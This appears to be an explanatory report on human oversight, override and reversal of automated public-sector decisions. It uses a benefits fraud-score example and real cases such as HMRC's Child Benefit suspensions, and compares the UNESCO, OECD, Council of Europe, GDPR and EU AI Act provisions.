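# The human ability to intervene in or reverse automated decisions: what governance principles ask for and what it takes in practice

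## What it means to intervene in or reverse an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that a computer system produces, with or without a human taking part. Public offices and companies use these systems to help decide who gets a welfare payment, a loan, a job interview or urgent medical attention. Some systems learn patterns from data, as most of what people now call AI does, and others apply rules that a programmer wrote. UNESCO (the United Nations body for education, science and culture), the OECD (an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and similar bodies have adopted principles under which people must be able to oversee, override, challenge or correct these decisions. The assigned task of monitoring a system and intervening when needed is usually called human oversight.

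"Intervening" covers acts as different as a clerk refusing to sign a letter and a minister scrapping a computer system two years after its launch. The clerk needs to know about one case and acts before anyone is harmed, while the minister needs to know about thousands of cases and acts after many people have been harmed.

### One family and one score

Suppose a benefits office pays part of a family's rent. Each month a program compares the family's claim with payroll records and calculates a fraud score from 0 to 100. If the score is 80 or above, the office suspends the family's housing benefit. This month, with rent due in ten days, the family scores 87 even though nobody has cheated. The father's employer changed its name in a takeover, so the payroll file lists his wage once under each name, and the program adds the two together.

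Something close to this happened at HMRC, the UK's tax authority. In August 2025 it began a large-scale comparison of Child Benefit records with airline travel data to find parents who had left the country and were still claiming. By October it had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants. More than 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC was matching two databases and used no AI score, but the mechanism is the same. It had removed an early check against payroll records that it had used in its pilot, and many more eligible people lost their money as a result.

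The match also found many claims that should have ended. HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, against 54% in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's full report, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). An official who restored every payment without judging each case would therefore have paid many people who were not eligible.

### Five ways for a person to act

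With **prior approval**, the program proposes the suspension, and nothing happens until a caseworker agrees. She works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the provider, which develops and supplies it. To judge this family's case, she must see both wage entries, notice that the amounts are identical, and have time to ring the employer. If she does, the family loses nothing and may never hear of the matter. If she signs without looking, the suspension goes ahead and the record shows that a person approved it.

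**Override.** Suppose the office instead has the suspension take effect after five days unless somebody cancels it. A caseworker who cancels it overrides the program, meaning that she sets aside or replaces one of its outputs. She needs everything she needed for prior approval, and she also has to know that the case exists and has a deadline. If she is off sick for a week, the family loses its money, whereas under prior approval it would keep it.

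In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes three kinds of override: rejecting an output until new information arrives, changing the decision in the case at hand, and changing the data or thresholds that produced it. For the family, the caseworker could hold the suspension until the employer writes back, pay the benefit anyway, or delete the duplicate wage and have the program score the family again. Only deleting the duplicate corrects the mistake itself, but it also requires the most understanding, because she has to find out why the score came out at 87.

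**Stopping** a program means halting it so that it produces no further decisions. A team leader might do this when she notices that forty families with the same employer crossed 80 on the same morning. She needs a view of the pattern, the authority to act on it and a working switch, but she doesn't need to know what went wrong or anything about a particular family. Stopping the program protects families whose cases it has not yet decided, but it does not reverse the forty suspensions that have already taken effect. While the program is off, real fraud continues and staff must do the program's work by hand.

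**Review and reversal for one person.** After receiving the letter, the family calls the office and asks for a review. A reviewer is a person who checks a system's output or an affected person's complaint and may change the result. Here, the reviewer compares the payslips with the payroll file and cancels the suspension. Reversal means cancelling a decision already in effect and putting right its consequences as far as possible, so the reviewer has to know what happened to the family in the meantime as well as what was wrong with the score. By now the rent is late, the parents have borrowed money and the landlord has sent a notice. Back pay will cover the rent but not the interest on the loan, and the landlord may not withdraw the notice.

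HMRC's attempts at repair illustrate how partial a reversal can be. It reinstated some payments automatically, apologised, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63. It is unclear from these totals whether the other eligible claimants lost little or never asked for compensation.

**Withdrawal** means repairing, suspending or retiring the whole system. The head of the office, the provider or a minister can do this, and a court or regulator can force it. One family's file is not enough to justify it. Whoever decides has to know how often the score is wrong, for which people, and whether a repair would fix it. By then, the system has harmed everyone it has wrongly scored since launch, and withdrawal alone does not compensate them.

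To pay them back, the office must first find them, which can be hard. When New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development fell behind with paperwork in 2026, some people wrongly lost their benefits for a time. The cause was slow processing by staff, with no sign of an algorithm's error, and the ministry has since repaid them. But the ministry had no total for the people who lost money or for the length of the gaps in their payments, according to *Another bungle over benefits* in the Otago Daily Times. It held those details only in each person's own file. That makes it difficult for outsiders to check that everyone was repaid.

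HMRC repaired its system and kept it. In the autumn of 2025 it brought back the payroll check, and since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments. The chance to intervene now comes before the money stops. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, regards the period before an output takes effect, when a person can still act, as the most consequential stage for oversight (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

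Usually no single person holds all of these powers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) sort overseers into layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist changes one report, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue that overseers can succeed only if they are able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and if the action is feasible given its cost, the effort and the time left. A caseworker with full authority and two hundred files a day has permission to intervene, but doing so is probably not feasible.

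### Asking for a review and being able to change the result

A family's right to ask for a review of an automated decision is separate from the reviewer's power to change it, and an office can provide either without the other.

Suppose the family can complain, but the clerk who handles the complaint is told only to confirm that the program ran correctly. It did, but on bad data, and the clerk has no power to reverse the decision, so the suspension stands. Oversight bodies can also lack the power to intervene. According to the EDPS, when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

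If the caseworker can cancel any suspension, but the letter to the family mentions neither a program nor a way to object, a mistaken suspension is corrected only if she happens to notice it. An office that checks one suspension in fifty has much the same problem. The EDPS warns that people outside such a sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, with no immediate route to redress.

People may also have formal authority to change an automated decision but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Writers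 on the subject use "meaningful human control" to mean that human influence must be real and not only formal, though their theories differ on what makes it real.

Herrmann holds that review and intervention are inseparable, since anyone who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. This seems right as advice to a designer, but it is too hopeful as a description of institutions, so it helps to ask separately whether people have the right to intervene and whether they have the power to do so.

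### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the literature describes the human as being "in" or "on" the loop, but uses these terms inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest definitions, which are based on cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Prior approval puts the caseworker in the loop. The five-day cancellation rule puts her on the loop, and the power to stop the program puts the team leader on the loop too.

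Keeping a person "in the loop" is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A caseworker who must approve every suspension is still in the loop if she clicks "approve" without reading, because the program cannot proceed without her click. Baum and Laux reserve the term human oversight for an on-the-loop role whose holder is prepared and actually able to intervene. They argue that this ability to intervene can protect people better than a required approval that is always given. They also warn that someone who does both jobs may be too involved in clearing files to notice that the process is failing, so they suggest adding an independent overseer at another level or designing the screen to highlight disagreements with the program.

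*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third position, the human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. According to the paper, approving each case gives the strongest control but is slow and degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises, while aggregate review can handle the volume but catches harm to individuals late. It proposes mixing the positions according to the stakes. The benefits office, for example, might review periodic statistics for decisions that grant a benefit and require prior approval for any suspension that affects a household with children.

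Baum and Laux distinguish on-the-loop control that can still change a decision before it takes effect, control that comes afterwards and shapes only later decisions, and control that sets limits in advance. The first two differ in whether the decision has taken effect, not in how much time has passed. An office that holds Monday's suspensions for a check on Friday can still prevent harm to the families concerned, whereas auditing last week's suspensions can only improve next week's. Setting the threshold at 80, and revising it when the results look bad, is control in advance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, uses this scheme to place a system that people review periodically in the after-the-fact group.

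A reversal for one family does not fit neatly into any of these, because it comes after the decision has taken effect but applies to that decision, not future ones. This is a good reason to treat reversal as a separate form of intervention.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

In the example so far, the program suspends payments itself unless a person intervenes. Many organisations would say that their program only advises. It shows the caseworker a score with the words "suspension recommended", or just moves the file to the top of her pile, and she decides. Such a program is usually called a decision-support system.

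A system that recommends differs from one that decides, since a person who has to decide can choose differently. But the difference can be smaller than it seems, because the program has already selected which records count and how much. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises the deployer to treat the system as if it acted on its own. Data protection law uses a related term, "solely automated", which means, roughly, that no human had a real influence on the outcome.

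Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In the benefits office, a caseworker would show this bias if she suspended the father's benefit because the score is 87, even though the payslips in front of her show one job and one wage.

Even a system that only selects cases for human review affects people. In *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer published by the UK Parliament, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stated that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports that the department has also confirmed it is testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for review in Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The department says its staff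 will always make the decisions on the selected cases. The two statements are compatible, but the first depends heavily on the word "directly". The Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the trial, says 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so most people under review go through a process that finds none.

The DWP's earlier algorithm for housing benefit had a similar problem. The department justified its rollout with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the data on its later use. Over three years of real use, two-thirds of the claims marked as potentially high risk were legitimate, according to official figures reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible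 fraud and error* (2024). A human reviewer could clear those households only after investigating each one.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether somebody would really have helped the family involves several questions, and no single kind of evidence answers them all. The principles of UNESCO, the OECD and similar bodies show what governments have agreed that people in the family's position should be able to do. Laws set out who owes the family what, and regulators' tests show how an inspector would distinguish a caseworker who looked at the case from one who only clicked through it. Rulings and enforcement cases show how those duties hold up in disputes, but only in those that somebody pursued.

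Theory addresses why human involvement should matter and under what conditions it does. Experimenters can plant an error like the double wage and count how many participants catch it, but the participants are seldom tired officials with a backlog of cases. Records from working systems show how often officials depart from a program's recommendations, but not whether they were right to, and a low rate can mean a good program or a passive staff. Appeals data show how often reviewers change the result for people who appeal, but leave out everyone who never did. Engineers can establish whether anyone is able to stop the program and undo what it has done, which for the family means getting the rent paid before the landlord goes to court.

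## What the UNESCO, OECD and other international principles say

UNESCO's member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Its 141 paragraphs cover subjects as varied as museums and mental health, and a small share of them deals with a person's power to intervene. States apply it "on a voluntary basis". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a few pages long and is not legally binding either, although the OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty that would bind the states that ratify it, but too few have done so for it to enter into force.

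These texts are good evidence of what governments were prepared to agree to in public, and the surviving drafts show some of what they would not accept. They are poor evidence of practice, because a government could endorse all three and still run a benefits office with no one to review automated decisions.

It is also uncertain which systems the principles cover. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A program that has learned from past cases how to score fraud risk fits this definition. HMRC's comparison of Child Benefit records with travel data arguably doesn't, although thousands of eligible parents lost their payments because of it. UNESCO declines to give a single definition and describes systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which also leaves the coverage unclear.

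### When a person should decide first

Under paragraph 26 of the UNESCO text, "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, and to those that may involve life and death. In a benefits office, this would mean that a person approves such decisions before they take effect, because a person has to catch a mistake in advance if nobody can correct it later. An office that can easily undo its mistakes may let the program act first.

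A housing office and a family could disagree about whether a suspended benefit is easy to reverse. The office could argue that it can pay the arrears next month, while the family could point to the interest on its loan and the landlord's notice. The family seems to have the better argument. But paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation calls for human approval where decisions "are understood to have" an impact that is irreversible or hard to reverse, and it doesn't specify who decides this. In practice it will usually be the office. Paragraph 40 says people should get a meaningful explanation with a decision when its impact on them is "not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". An office that classes its suspensions as easily reversible therefore avoids both the approval and the explanation.

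Paragraph 26 also sets no standard for how the person decides, so a caseworker who approves two hundred suspensions in an afternoon without opening a file has still formally decided every one.

Paragraphs 35 and 36 are headed "Human oversight and determination", but they are mostly about responsibility. States should ensure that responsibility can be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity at every stage of a system's life. Oversight includes both oversight by individuals and "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". People may choose to rely on AI for efficacy and to cede control "in limited contexts", as long as the choice remains theirs and they stay responsible for the results. Under this wording, a manager at the benefits office could decide once that the program will suspend every claim that scores 80 or more. The office would be responsible for the consequences, and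 nobody would have to look at the family's file.

Paragraph 36 ends, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, whereas paragraph 26 includes no exceptions. The states agreed that the Recommendation should be understood as a whole, but this does little to resolve the difference.

In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital, an organisation that follows human rights in digital policy, comments on the final draft. It welcomed the life-and-death sentence as an improvement but called the language too weak, and wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision may produce legal effects or have serious human rights implications. This condition is close to the one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It would clearly cover the family, since a suspension has legal effects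 whether or not the office can reverse it.

The criticism is fair, though Global Partners Digital quoted only the life-and-death sentence, and the adopted paragraph 26 covers more. Under its own proposal, a person would have to decide every benefit claim, including the many that nobody disputes, because granting a benefit also produces legal effects. Caseworkers with two hundred files a day would get more, and they would have less time for the ones where a mistake does lasting harm. Reversibility is the better test for when a person must decide, if somebody other than the office judges what is reversible.

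### Asking a person to look again

Paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which comes under transparency, says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms. They should also have the option of making submissions to a designated staff member, at a company or a public institution, who is "able to review and correct the decision". The reviewer therefore needs the power to change the result, and a clerk who may only confirm that the program ran correctly would not meet this standard.

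It leaves a lot out, however. The staff member works for the organisation that made the decision. Nobody has to answer the submission within a certain time or give reasons for rejecting it, and the suspension can continue in the meantime. A reviewer who finds the double wage is able to correct the decision but is not required to.

The family would have to look to UNESCO's paragraphs on remedies for help with the loan interest and the landlord's notice. Paragraph 29 provides for an effective remedy against discrimination and "biased algorithmic determination", which probably doesn't cover a payroll mix-up. Paragraph 55 is broader. Under it, states should ensure that harms caused through AI systems are investigated and redressed, through strong enforcement and remediation by companies. This comes closest to reversal in the full sense of putting the consequences right. But the duty falls on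 the government, so the family has no claim against the office until a government creates one.

### Doctors, judges and workers

The later chapters of the UNESCO text apply the principles unevenly to particular fields, with the firmest rule in health. Under paragraph 123(e), states should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist. The rule applies whether or not a decision can be reversed, so it covers a sore throat as well as heart surgery.

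Paragraph 63 twice calls for human oversight when courts use AI, but doesn't explain what a judge would have to do to provide it. Under paragraph 113, people whose social media posts are removed should get prompt notice of the reasons and a way to appeal, but the appeal need not go to a human. Paragraph 127 says users should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system that imitates human or animal characteristics and to "request human intervention". That would help the family if a chatbot answered its call to the benefits office, but not against the program that suspended the payment, because that program doesn't converse with anyone.

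The labour chapter of the UNESCO Recommendation (paragraphs 116 to 120) covers skills, retraining, research and competitive markets. It doesn't address algorithms that reject applicants or rate staff, and it contains no right to human review. A worker whom an algorithm has marked for dismissal has to rely on the general provision in paragraph 38. Under paragraph 62, governments that buy systems for sensitive uses, including welfare and employment, should let oversight authorities monitor the systems' social and economic impact. Monitoring might reveal a faulty system, but it wouldn't get an individual worker's case reopened.

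Under paragraph 57 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, governments should assess their own existing and proposed AI systems and prohibit the use of any whose adoption would violate human rights obligations. This can mean withdrawing a system already in use, but the authority that wants the system is also the one that judges it.

UNESCO expects organisations to put much of this into practice through Ethical Impact Assessment, which identifies a system's benefits and risks and ways to prevent harm. Governments should set a procedure for public authorities, and each assessment should establish oversight mechanisms and provide for external review. The Recommendation contains no questionnaire and leaves UNESCO to develop the methodology, but its paragraphs can easily be turned into questions for the benefits office: which suspensions would be hard to undo, who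 receives submissions, and whether that person can cancel a suspension without asking a manager. Paragraph 51, which calls for research into how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions, suggests a less obvious question about automation bias: what do caseworkers do when the score and the payslips disagree?

### What changed in the OECD's text in 2024

The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, largely in response to generative AI. Four of the provisions matter for human intervention.

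Principle 1.2(b) is the general provision. It asks AI actors, meaning organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's life, to implement safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Giardini and Fritz (2024) point out in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* that the phrase was "human determination" until 2024. On their ordinary meaning, the new words are broader but weaker, because determining something means deciding it, whereas overseeing can mean only watching a process that decides by default. An office that moved from prior approval to the five-day cancellation rule would have reduced human determination but could still claim to provide oversight. It isn't clear that the drafters intended this. The old wording did not guarantee much either, since "such as" makes human involvement only an example of a safeguard.

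Under OECD principle 1.3(iv), AI actors should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The OECD principles don't require anyone to hear the challenge, or to reverse the decision if the challenge is right. If the office sent the family a clear letter listing both wage entries, it would have done its part under 1.3(iv), even if the letter also said that the office's decisions are final. Accountability under principle 1.5 might support an objection, but only in general terms.

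Under OECD Principle 1.4(b), mechanisms should ensure that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Giardini and Fritz count this among the 2024 additions. Here "overridden" applies to the whole system, whereas a caseworker overrides a single output, so the clause is closer to stopping or withdrawing a system. It does not cover the forty families whose suspensions have already taken effect.

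Principle 1.4(b) also doesn't specify who should do the overriding. The OECD's background note to the revision describes systems that people can override, repair or retire "by human interaction", but the principle that governments adopted omits those words. A monitoring program that shuts the fraud score down automatically seems to satisfy 1.4(b), and this may be preferable in some settings because a machine can react faster than a team leader.

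Under OECD Principle 1.5(b), on traceability, AI actors should be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. This may help with reversing decisions more than the wording suggests. An office with traceable decisions could at least list the people who wrongly lost money, which New Zealand's welfare ministry could not do. The OECD text has no clause on paying them back.

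### A treaty that lost its right to human review

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Its full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The Convention contains no right to human review of automated decisions, though it came close to including one.

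Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, describes how a right to human review was dropped from the Council of Europe's convention during drafting. In December 2021 the preparatory committee recommended a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The first draft, of June 2022, included such a right, along with the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human. The right to review had been removed by July 2023 and the option of dealing with a human by December. A bracketed mention of the importance of human review remained until it was removed at the final reading. The Council's Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly both asked unsuccessfully for human review to be restored.

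The negotiators met in private, so the records do not show who objected. According to accounts that Amoroso cites, the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement. Critics saw the concession as a way to win signatures from outside Europe. If so, states accepted a reviewer "able to review and correct" in UNESCO's voluntary text but resisted a much simpler right when it might have bound them.

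The remaining duties still offer some protection. Under Article 14, affected persons should get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system, which covers cases where an office says its program only advises. They must also have an effective way to complain to competent authorities. Article 15 adds "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where a system significantly affects human rights, and Article 16(4) requires each state to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Article 8 mentions oversight, but Amoroso explains that this means audits and supervisory bodies, not necessarily a human check on individual decisions.

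Human review appears only in the treaty's Explanatory Report. The Council of Europe (2024) gives review by humans, before or after a decision, as an example of the Article 15 safeguards, and adds that the reviewers should, where appropriate, have "the necessary competence, training and authority". It also states that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso therefore concludes that the report can help to explain Article 15 but creates no obligation. He argues that states may have the duty anyway, because human rights law already obliges them to protect people against foreseeable harm, and human judgment can catch errors that machines make and people don't. A court may one day accept this argument, but that would be a slow remedy for someone who needs a decision reversed within days.

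The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

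Signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as Portfolio notes, but they need not change their laws. Even after the treaty enters into force, how it applies to companies will vary among the parties. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private actors, and the EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

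Two other instruments add little for people affected by automated decisions. The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI encourages human oversight and gives the review of automated decisions as an example, but it is not binding. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It deals mainly with managing the risks of those systems and is not aimed mainly at users such as a benefits office with a scoring program.

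### The commitments side by side

| Form of intervention | Who holds it | Trigger | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval (UNESCO, para. 26) | A human, otherwise unspecified | Impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death | "should"; "are understood to have" |
| Prior approval in health care (UNESCO, para. 123(e)) | Humans, presumably clinicians | Any diagnosis or treatment | None beyond "should" |
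| Review and correction of one decision (UNESCO, para. 38) | A designated staff member | The affected person makes a submission | "should"; "option" |
| Safeguards such as human oversight (OECD, 1.2(b)) | AI actors | None specified | "such as"; "appropriate to the context"; "state of the art" |
| Challenge to an output (OECD, 1.3(iv)) | The affected person, with information from AI actors | An adverse effect | "appropriate to the context" |
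| Override, repair or retirement of a system (OECD, 1.4(b)) | Nobody named | Risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour | "as appropriate"; "as needed" |
| Contesting a decision and complaining (Council of Europe convention, Art. 14) | The affected person, before competent authorities | A system may significantly affect human rights | "to the extent remedies are required"; "consistent with its domestic legal system" |
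| Ban on a use (Council of Europe convention, Art. 16(4)) | The state | The state considers the use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | A duty to assess the need only |

### What the family's reviewer would still lack

None of the provisions says how much a reviewer has to know. UNESCO's "able to review and correct" implies some authority and skill, and the treaty's Explanatory Report mentions both, but a deployer can claim to meet either standard on paper. Poland's employment services probably could have made that claim, since their advisers had formal authority to override decisions but little practical ability to do so.

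Paragraph 38 also sets no deadline, so a review that takes three months satisfies it as well as one that takes three days, though only the faster one saves the family's tenancy. Nor is there a rule on whether a complaint has to be free, or on who pays for enough caseworkers to read the files. The lack of a rule on paying for caseworkers probably does more damage, because an office can adopt every principle in the table without spending anything if it assigns the reviews to people who are already too busy.

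The principles give the least attention to proof that human review works. In paragraph 64, UNESCO calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". Human oversight isn't on that list, although it could be measured, for instance by planting known errors among the files and counting how many the caseworkers catch. The principles don't oblige deployers to run such tests or to publish how often reviewers change a result.

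### Should the principles be more specific?

*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's policy blog, argues for keeping the OECD's AI principles general. Because countries differ in culture and wealth, it argues, non-binding principles let each government adapt them at a manageable pace. It adds that flexible wording survives changes in technology that would make a more prescriptive text outdated. The post treats the principles' endorsement by 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, as a sign that the approach works.

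This argument justifies some flexibility. It makes sense for one country to send complaints to an ombudsman and another to a tribunal, and the history of the Council of Europe's treaty suggests that insisting on a firm right can leave the text with no right. But countries can set different deadlines for a review and still agree that there must be one, and no local condition explains why a reviewer should lack the power to change the result.

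Endorsements are also weak evidence that principles change anything. Giardini and Fritz matched 74 regulatory requirements from AI rules around the world to the OECD principles. After the 2024 revision, the share under accountability rose by 8 per cent, to 32 per cent, mainly because the OECD had moved its risk management clauses from one heading to another. A match shows that a rule and a principle concern the same subject, which could happen even if the legislators had never read the OECD's text.

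The OECD's definition of an AI system is better evidence of influence. The Council of Europe's treaty repeats it almost word for word, and *Evolving with innovation* reports that the EU, Japan and the United States have also drawn on it. The definition is among the most exact passages in the OECD document, so its spread counts against the idea that only loose wording gets adopted. Legislators have much less to copy from the clauses on oversight. To turn principle 1.4(b) into law, they still have to decide who may override the system, how quickly those people must act and who pays for the staff whose job is to notice when it goes wrong.

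## What binding laws require

A regulator can fine a housing office for breaking data protection law, but not for ignoring UNESCO's Recommendation. Statutes also have to settle details that principles leave open, including what triggers the duty to provide human review, who must be able to act, what that person must be able to do, by when, and which exceptions apply. The trigger matters most, because a family whose case doesn't meet it can't use the right to human review.

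The text of a statute shows what the family can demand, but not whether offices comply. Several of these laws are too new for anyone to know whether they do.

### The GDPR: a prohibition with three exceptions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators and the EU's highest court treat this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. Suspending a family's housing benefit has legal effects, so a benefits office can let a program do it without an official taking part only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

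An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The person who intervenes acts for the organisation that made the decision. Article 22 doesn't define what this person must be able to do, although a right to contest would mean little if nobody could change the result. Article 12 gives the organisation one month from the request to respond, or up to three if the case is complex or the requester has made many requests. It also makes requests free unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

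The benefits office, however, would rely on an authorising law. The GDPR's explicit right to human intervention covers only decisions based on contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and its legislators choose those measures. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards, but the preamble is not binding. A customer whom a bank's program refuses a credit card can therefore demand human intervention under the GDPR itself, while the family's right to it depends on the national benefits law, which may well include an ordinary appeal.

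A month is also too long for a family whose rent is due in ten days, and Article 22 doesn't oblige the office to keep paying in the meantime. Article 16 may help the family more, because it gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data, such as the double wage entry, corrected without undue delay. It applies whether or not an official took part in the decision, but correcting the record does not by itself restore the money.

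### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the Commission's wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

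Regulators have read "necessary" strictly. A bank that could ask a loan officer to decide has trouble showing that it needs a program to decide alone. The amendment would remove that difficulty. It would also replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would cease to be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The amendment would leave the paragraph on human intervention unchanged, so a loan applicant would lose an argument against being judged by a program but could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

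The Council of the EU, in which national governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite from its first compromise text in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion and urged governments to reject any reopening of the subject. But according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, several delegations asked for a compromise, and the Presidency (the government that chairs the talks) put an amendment back. This version keeps the prohibition and the three exceptions unchanged and moves the easing for contracts into a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

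The Council of the EU (2026) kept that recital in its third compromise text, drawn up in May. Under it, an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could take it, but if several automated methods work equally well, it should use the least intrusive one. Recitals guide judges without binding them, so a court could still read "necessary" strictly. The change is smaller than the one the Commission wanted, but it goes in the same direction.

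Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 applies unchanged until the two institutions adopt a common text. The easing for contracts would not affect the family anyway, because the office suspends the benefit under a statute.

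### The EU AI Act: duties that depend on what the system is for

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including systems that screen job applicants, rate people's creditworthiness, or help public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. This list probably covers the fraud score. If so, the duties apply whether the program suspends payments itself or only advises a caseworker. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do minor preparatory work, unless they profile people.

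Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
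- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

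Article 14 requires that people be able to do everything on the list above, but it doesn't require anyone to do so in a given case. The fraud score's provider could comply by showing both wage entries on the caseworker's screen, warning her about over-reliance and giving her a working cancel button. Whether she ever presses it depends largely on the deployer. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An office that gives each caseworker two hundred files a day would struggle to show that it supports them, but the Act sets no maximum workload and no deadline for correcting an output.

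Reversing an output under Article 14 means undoing the score or the suspension. The article doesn't require the office to pay the interest on the family's loan or write to the landlord.

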